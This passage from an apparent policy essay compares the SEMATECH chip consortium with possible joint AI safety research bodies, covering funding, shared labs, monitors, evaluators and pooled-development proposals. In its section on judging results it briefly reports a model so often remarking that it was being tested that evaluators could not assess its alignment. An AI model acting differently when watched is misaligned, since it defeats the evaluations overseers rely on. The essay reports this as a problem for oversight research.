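Many of the members buy AI or sell protection against its misuse, so the alliance resembles SEMATECH's vertical cooperation, except that some of the main suppliers are absent. Its exchange could collect reports from far more organisations than the Forum's can. But unless OpenAI and Anthropic joined or agreed to report, it would miss much of what happens inside those two companies, which disclosed that summer's most serious incidents. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because the companies that run them need chips.

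### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The most expensive new body is the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that the UK government announced on 24 October 2026. It has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments.

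*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies' share consists of credits, access to models and technical support instead of cash. At face value, that share is two-thirds of the total. Face value can overstate what the companies spend, a weakness that PNGV's accounts shared. If it costs a developer 30p to supply what it normally sells for £1, then £100 million of credits costs it £30 million. The credits may still be worth their full price to the lab if it would otherwise have bought that much computing from those two companies.

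The lab's first tasks are to use AI against disease, not to find out whether AI models are safe, though some of its research will concern dangers that AI makes worse. Google DeepMind's scientists are due to work with the lab on particular projects, and Anthropic will provide technical support. The published plans do not require the companies' scientists to work with one another.

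## Which features would transfer to joint AI safety research

Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the 2023 joint announcement by the Forum's four founding AI companies, put advancing safety research first among the Forum's objectives. The companies have not yet set up a joint research programme like SEMATECH's. SEMATECH's rules worked because of conditions in the chip industry, only some of which hold among frontier AI developers.

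| Feature | What made it work at SEMATECH | Does this hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory dues | Chip sales were a simple base, and 14 firms shared the cost | Partly: they have the money, but there are few of them and no obvious base |
| Government match | Members paid their half largely in cash, which auditors could check | Doubtful: developers often give credits and access instead |
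| Engineers on loan | Much of the skill was hard to write down | Probably, for shorter stays |
| Common facility | Suppliers needed a clean room they could not afford | Yes, for outside researchers who need secure access to models |
| Work through suppliers | Every member gained from a better machine | Yes for tools, less so for evaluators |
| Exclusive early access | Members lost nothing when outsiders had to wait | No: a careless outsider endangers everyone |
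| Two years' notice | Equipment projects took years | No: AI changes too fast |
| An end to the subsidy | Members gained enough to go on paying | Only for research that saves them money |
| Outside review | Reviewers could measure circuit lines and yields | No: alignment has no agreed measure |

### Who gains from safety research

A better etching machine mainly benefits the chipmakers that buy it and their customers, but a safer AI model also protects people who have no dealings with the company that made it. For this reason Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected AI companies to spend too little on safety. They compared an unsafe AI system to a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Buyers of AI systems also find it hard to judge how safe they are, so they cannot easily reward a careful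 company. And the worst accidents might do more damage than any company could pay for.

Suppose a research project costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a serious AI accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the four leading developers a combined $6 billion in lost customers and new restrictions, and the public $30 billion. On average, then, the project is worth $60 million to the developers and $300 million to the public. No developer would pay for it alone, and even if all four shared the bill, together they would lose $40 million.

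The six chipmakers in the wafer example were better placed, because their combined savings exceeded the cost. A consortium lets its members capture the benefits that each firm's research gives the others, but not the benefits it gives everyone else. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's β likewise counts only spillovers between firms.

If the government paid half the cost of the safety project, as it did at SEMATECH, the developers would spend $50 million to gain $60 million. A law that made them pay for more of the public's losses could also make the project worthwhile for them, without a subsidy. The commitment hypothesis, in which a consortium binds its members to research they would otherwise skip, therefore fits this kind of research better than it fitted SEMATECH. But developers already do some safety work in their own interest, such as finding jailbreaks that would embarrass them. The sharing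 hypothesis applies to that work, and developers could save money by pooling it, even without government help.

Competition adds to the problem, because a company that takes care may fall behind one that doesn't. Askell and colleagues describe this as a game between two companies. The invented numbers below show how much one company gains from each choice.

| | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
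|---|---|---|
| Careless | 12 | 4 |
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Careful, after joint research makes care cheaper | 13 | 3 |

Without joint research, carelessness has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both companies end up with 4 when they could have had 10 each. If joint research lowers the cost of care by 3, and p is the chance that the rival will be careful, care is worth 13p + 3(1 − p) and carelessness 12p + 4(1 − p), so care is the better choice when p is above one half. Joint research can therefore help even if it only lowers the cost of safety, but each company still has to trust the other to be careful.

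The argument assumes that a company gains a good deal by being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They also argue that drug companies gain from reaching the market early but don't compete by neglecting safety, because regulation, liability and customers make neglect expensive.

Experience in two other industries suggests that cooperation works better when a regulator oversees it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run, inspects plants and spreads good practice. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues think the reason may be that a government regulator monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose real penalties.

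### Dues and a government match

Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year. At SEMATECH's rate of 1% of sales, the two would owe $1 billion a year, five times SEMATECH's whole budget. With SEMATECH's cap of $15 million per member, they would pay only $30 million, or 0.03% of their revenue.

An AI consortium would need a much higher cap on each member's contribution, or no cap, but it would then depend heavily on a few members. In July, Axios (2026) reported a higher estimate of the two companies' combined revenue, about $120 billion, of which Anthropic earned roughly 60%. If the two companies paid half of a consortium's costs in proportion to revenue, and a government paid the rest, Anthropic would supply about 30% of the budget, whereas no SEMATECH member could supply more than 7.5%.

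It is not clear that safety researchers could use $1 billion a year well. Funding every application it received, including the weak ones, would have cost the Alignment Project around £360 million at its average grant of about £450,000. Experiments on large models could use far more money, because computing power is expensive.

Revenue is also an awkward base for dues. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earn most of their money from things other than AI, and nobody can say exactly how much of Google's search revenue is due to AI. AI revenue is also growing very fast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors, reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. At that rate, dues set at 1% of last year's revenue would be less than 0.2% of this year's.

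Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* suggests pledges of computing power instead. One company would set aside 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3%, and so on. Neither would risk much at any step. The companies could also sign an assurance contract, under which nobody has to contribute until enough others have signed. The contract would help to get a consortium started, which SEMATECH's founders found hard to do without the government, but it would not stop a member from cutting its contribution later.

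Many safety researchers lack computing power, so pledges of it would be useful. But their value would be easy to exaggerate, like that of the in-kind contributions to PNGV and the AI Biosecurity Lab, so a government that matched such pledges would have to count them at cost.

Fully matching $1 billion in dues would cost the government ten times what the Defense Department paid SEMATECH each year. Voters might reasonably ask why companies of this size need the money. The government could answer that it was paying for the public's share of the benefit, but that would be convincing only if the developers would not have done the research anyway. A compulsory levy on every frontier developer would cost taxpayers less and, unlike SEMATECH's dues, would also reach companies that preferred to stay out.

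### What rivals could share

Some safety research is hard to share because it also makes a model more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. This makes the model both better behaved and a better product, so developers have good reason to fund such work themselves and little reason to give it to a competitor. They lose little by sharing research that only protects the public, but they also have less reason to fund it.

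Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for research that even the United States and China could do together. They asked whether cooperation in a given area would make AI more capable in general, help one side catch up, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in shared software. Two areas came out best:

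- Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it, preferably without learning anything else.
- Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules for protecting a model from theft.

Bucknall and colleagues judged shared infrastructure and joint evaluations more difficult. Computers and software for safety research can also help build stronger models. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may involve information that a government wants to keep secret.

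That last problem suggests that a government could bring knowledge to a consortium as well as money. It knows things about weapons and hostile states that AI companies do not, much as the national laboratories had expertise and equipment that the carmakers in PNGV lacked. A government might share this knowledge with American companies even if it would never share it with China.

The easiest areas to share are not necessarily the most valuable. Protocols mostly record what the participants already know, so the participants will not learn how to control a very capable model by agreeing on them.

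*The Singapore Consensus* is more optimistic. The first edition (2025) came out of a meeting that April and introduced "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would want to share widely for their own sake. Its example is Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. The 2026 edition says a shared research agenda serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". It lists some risk evaluations among the promising areas and cites Bucknall and colleagues in support, although they had placed evaluations among the harder ones.

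The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* has contributors who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei, which shows that people at rival companies can agree on what research the field needs. The chip industry's roadmaps began with the same kind of agreement, but they also set dates, and suppliers invested because they expected chipmakers to buy their products. *The Singapore Consensus* has no schedule or budget, and no company has promised to do any of the research.

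### Shared staff and a shared laboratory

SEMATECH's assignees were valuable because they took back to their companies skills that engineers found hard to describe in a report. AI safety researchers probably have such skills too, such as knowing which odd test results are worth investigating. But they already change employers often, as Brundage points out, so some of this knowledge spreads without a consortium.

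Lending staff would also answer a common objection to a separate safety laboratory, which is that it could draw safety researchers away from the companies where their work matters most. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises this concern about the international "AI Safety Project" it proposes, which would have its own computers, engineers and access to developers' models. It suggests letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company. SEMATECH's arrangement, in which engineers went back to their employers, would have much the same effect.

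The staff loans would have to be short. An engineer who spent 30 months in Austin, the longest term at SEMATECH, returned to a factory that still worked in much the same way. An AI researcher away that long would have a lot to relearn, so six months may be more realistic. The loans would also be expensive. SEMATECH reimbursed its members for their assignees' salaries, and Felstead mentions that AI companies compete for talent with ever larger pay packages.

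SEMATECH's factory was most useful to small suppliers that had nowhere else to test their machines. The equivalent in AI would be a secure laboratory where outside researchers could study models that their owners will not release.

How much access to a model researchers need depends on the research. According to *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, people can develop tests and simulate attacks by sending a model requests over an ordinary connection. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but interpretability researchers may not need the newest one, so developers could provide older models whose loss would matter less to them.

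Companies could also build a model together for this purpose, a form of collaboration that Felstead lists. Like the test chips that SEMATECH commissioned to get round AT&T's secrecy, the model would have no single owner with secrets to protect. But it might behave differently from the models people use, just as SEMATECH's small production line could not reproduce the problems of a full-sized factory.

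Felstead favours direct arrangements between developers over working through a body like the Forum, because direct arrangements allow binding commitments and a closer exchange of expertise. The chipmakers' behaviour supports this, since they kept their most valuable technology for alliances with partners they had chosen. But an arrangement between two companies does little for other developers, and any developer could produce a dangerous model.

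### Starting with toolmakers and evaluators

The nearest counterparts to SEMATECH's equipment suppliers are the companies and non-profits that test AI models, protect them from theft, monitor what they do, or make software for examining them. A consortium has good reason to start with these suppliers. A developer can explain what it needs from a monitoring tool without revealing how it trains its models, and it loses little if a competitor buys the same tool. The supplier can keep its intellectual property and sell to everyone, as most of SEMATECH's suppliers did.

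Developers could also agree on how to judge such tools, as SEMATECH's members did with their model of the full cost of owning a machine. Suppose two monitors catch the same number of dangerous requests. One costs $2 million a year and wrongly stops 1% of ordinary requests, while the other costs $5 million and wrongly stops 0.1%. For a developer that handles a billion requests a year and loses 50 cents on each one wrongly stopped, the first would cost $7 million in total and the second $5.5 million. Suppliers would have a reason to reduce false alarms if they knew that every developer compared monitors this way.

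Evaluators are a harder case because a developer that pays for an evaluation is buying a judgement of its own product and may prefer a favourable one, whereas chipmakers wanted to know the truth about the machines they bought. If a consortium of developers became the main customer for evaluations, evaluators might hesitate to report bad results. The consortium could avoid this by funding better testing methods while a government or an independent fund paid for the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release.

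This approach would also leave out research that only developers can do, such as changing how they train their most advanced models. SEMATECH's work with suppliers likewise left each member to work out its own manufacturing process.

### Early access, notice and withheld effort

SEMATECH discouraged free-riding by making outsiders wait for new chipmaking equipment. The delay did members no harm, and they were pleased to be ahead. In safety research, a delay could hurt members, because an accident at a company that lacked a new safeguard could harm the public and bring restrictions on the whole industry. The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* estimates that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If members of a safety consortium kept a new safeguard to themselves for six to nine months, as SEMATECH's members did with equipment, models as capable as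 theirs could already be in general use without it.

A safety consortium would therefore have to share most of its results immediately, except those that would help an attacker, and attract members in other ways. It could let them help choose the research, send their staff and meet the best outside researchers. Askell and colleagues suggest rewarding responsible behaviour with early access to the newest computing power. That would be a much stronger incentive than early access to a safety test, but excluded companies would complain, with some justification, that members were using safety to gain a commercial advantage.

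Requiring two years' notice to leave would also be a poor fit. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the few companies able to train frontier models do so only once or twice a year. A member that gave notice could train two to four models before it could leave. A company that expected its needs to change that quickly might refuse to join. A better rule would require a departing member to finish paying for the projects it had already approved, however long they took.

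As at SEMATECH, the rules could not fully prevent the damage done by a member that stayed but held back its best people or knowledge. Askell and colleagues note that companies may not be able to tell whether a competitor is keeping a promise to develop AI responsibly. Compliance may eventually be easier to verify in AI than in chipmaking. The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* calls for hardware that would let companies prove they were honouring a commitment without exposing their secrets. Such a system might confirm that a company had used 1% of its computing power for safety research, but it could not show whether the research was any good. Bucknall and colleagues describe methods for verifying the use of computing power as still at an early stage.

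### Ending the subsidy and judging the results

SEMATECH's members kept paying after their subsidy ended because they benefited from the consortium. Joint work on security tools or tests might also survive the end of a subsidy. The safety project in the earlier example would not, because the developers would again be paying $100 million for a benefit of $60 million. If a government announced in advance that its support would end, a consortium would have good reason to choose research that benefits its members over the research that most needs public money. A regular review of the subsidy would be safer than a fixed end date, so long as the reviewers could tell whether the research was working.

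SEMATECH's reviewers could measure line widths and yields, but there is no agreed measure of how well aligned a model is. Tests have also become harder to trust because some models can tell when they are being tested. The 2026 edition of *The Singapore Consensus* gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Apollo Research, the outside evaluator, could draw no reliable conclusion about the model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and someone has to check the overseeing systems too.

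If a consortium's funding depended on a test score, members would have a strong reason to improve the score by any means available. Reviewers would do better to ask whether members paid what they owed, gave researchers the access they had promised, and used the results. The last question may be the most important, because more research does not solve the problem of existing methods going unused. According to the 2026 edition, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In 1987, Webre similarly attributed part of Japan's lead in chipmaking to how its companies used machines that anyone could buy.

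Reviewers would also need the right to see the accounts, which PNGV's reviewers lacked, and to publish what they found.

### A common rival or a common danger

American chipmakers came together because they feared Japanese competition, and they responded by improving as fast as they could. Fear of China could also unite American AI developers, but it would give them a reason to hurry, which many safety researchers want to avoid. A consortium that Congress funded to beat China might find it hard to recommend delay.

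An AI safety consortium would also have less reason than SEMATECH did to keep its results from foreign competitors. SEMATECH's members would have lost sales if Japanese factories had adopted their improvements. American developers would be safer if Chinese ones adopted a good method for controlling AI systems, unless the method also made those systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited from avoiding accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing other secrets.

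A common danger might replace a common rival as the reason to cooperate. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework* reports on a statement about the pace of AI development signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Thinking Machines and Meta, among others. Signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs. The signatories worry that AI could soon speed up its own development so much that governments and the public can't keep up.

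So many signatures from rival companies suggest that the concern is widely shared, but signing a statement requires very little of a company. Danger is also a weaker motive than competition in one respect, because a developer that helps prevent a disaster shares the benefit with companies that did nothing, whereas each chipmaker that won back customers kept the profit.

### Proposals to pool AI development

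Several proposals go well beyond joint research. One is Brundage's version of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries own and run together. A growing group of companies and countries would first develop highly secure chips and data centres. Next they would work together on safety, with experts from each company attacking the others' models to find weaknesses, and would agree on how much risk to accept. They would combine their computing power and best methods only after these steps, to build AI well beyond human ability, and would then distribute the benefits around the world.

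Brundage mainly argues that a single project with a large lead could slow down when it needed to. The best safety engineer now helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Brundage acknowledges that the project could become a slow bureaucracy or put too much power in too few hands, and that he does not know how to treat military uses or exactly how to bring in China. He also expects parts of the plan to need special permission under antitrust law.

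The first two stages of Brundage's plan describe a research consortium, and companies could carry them out without the third. The third stage is closer to a merger, because AI developers would be pooling the product they sell. They would have to give up far more than SEMATECH's members did. Brundage argues that they might prefer this to heavy regulation or nationalisation, and that the project would be worthwhile even if only a few joined.

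Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, in which the American government would make the final decisions. It would begin with a pilot project to train one frontier model, and the partners would decide every one to two years whether to fund the next stage. This is a sensible way to avoid committing money for years in a fast-moving field. SEMATECH's founders, by contrast, built an expensive factory before agreeing on its purpose.

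In later stages, the partnership would get the most advanced chips before anyone else, and perhaps become their only buyer. This would solve the free-rider problem more thoroughly than SEMATECH did, but largely by forcing companies that wanted to work at the frontier to join.

Belfield ranks the partnership above both private companies and a purely national project on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy. He ranks a national project as more secure and puts the partnership last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements. He accepts that reducing about four frontier projects to perhaps one would concentrate power and could stifle different approaches. Mowery's warning about an industry uniting behind a single plan applies strongly here, because nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work.

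Some criticisms of these larger plans would also apply to a modest safety laboratory. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses and give leading companies an excuse to do less research of their own. The evidence that SEMATECH's members cut their own research is weak, but such cuts could have saved chipmakers money without any loss. In safety research, repeating work can be useful because a second team may catch an error or confirm a result, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models.

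Scientific megaprojects also have drawbacks as a model. Proposals for joint AI research often cite CERN and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose cost is shared by rival powers. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private fusion companies may overtake it. A safety project that fell nine years behind AI development would be of little use, even if many countries had joined.
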